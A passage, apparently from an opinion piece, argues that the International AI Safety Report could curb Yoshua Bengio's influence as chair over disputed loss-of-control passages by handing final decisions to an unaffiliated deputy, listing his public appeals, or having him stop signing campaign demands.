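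These measures label Bengio's opinions but do not limit his power over the text as chair. The International AI Safety Report could easily limit that power by giving the final decision on disputed passages about loss of control to a deputy who has signed none of the letters. It could also list Bengio's public appeals beside his name. Bengio could stop signing demands on questions that either body is still assessing. He would lose some influence as a campaigner until the reports came out, but governments have only two reports of this kind and can hear from many other campaigners.
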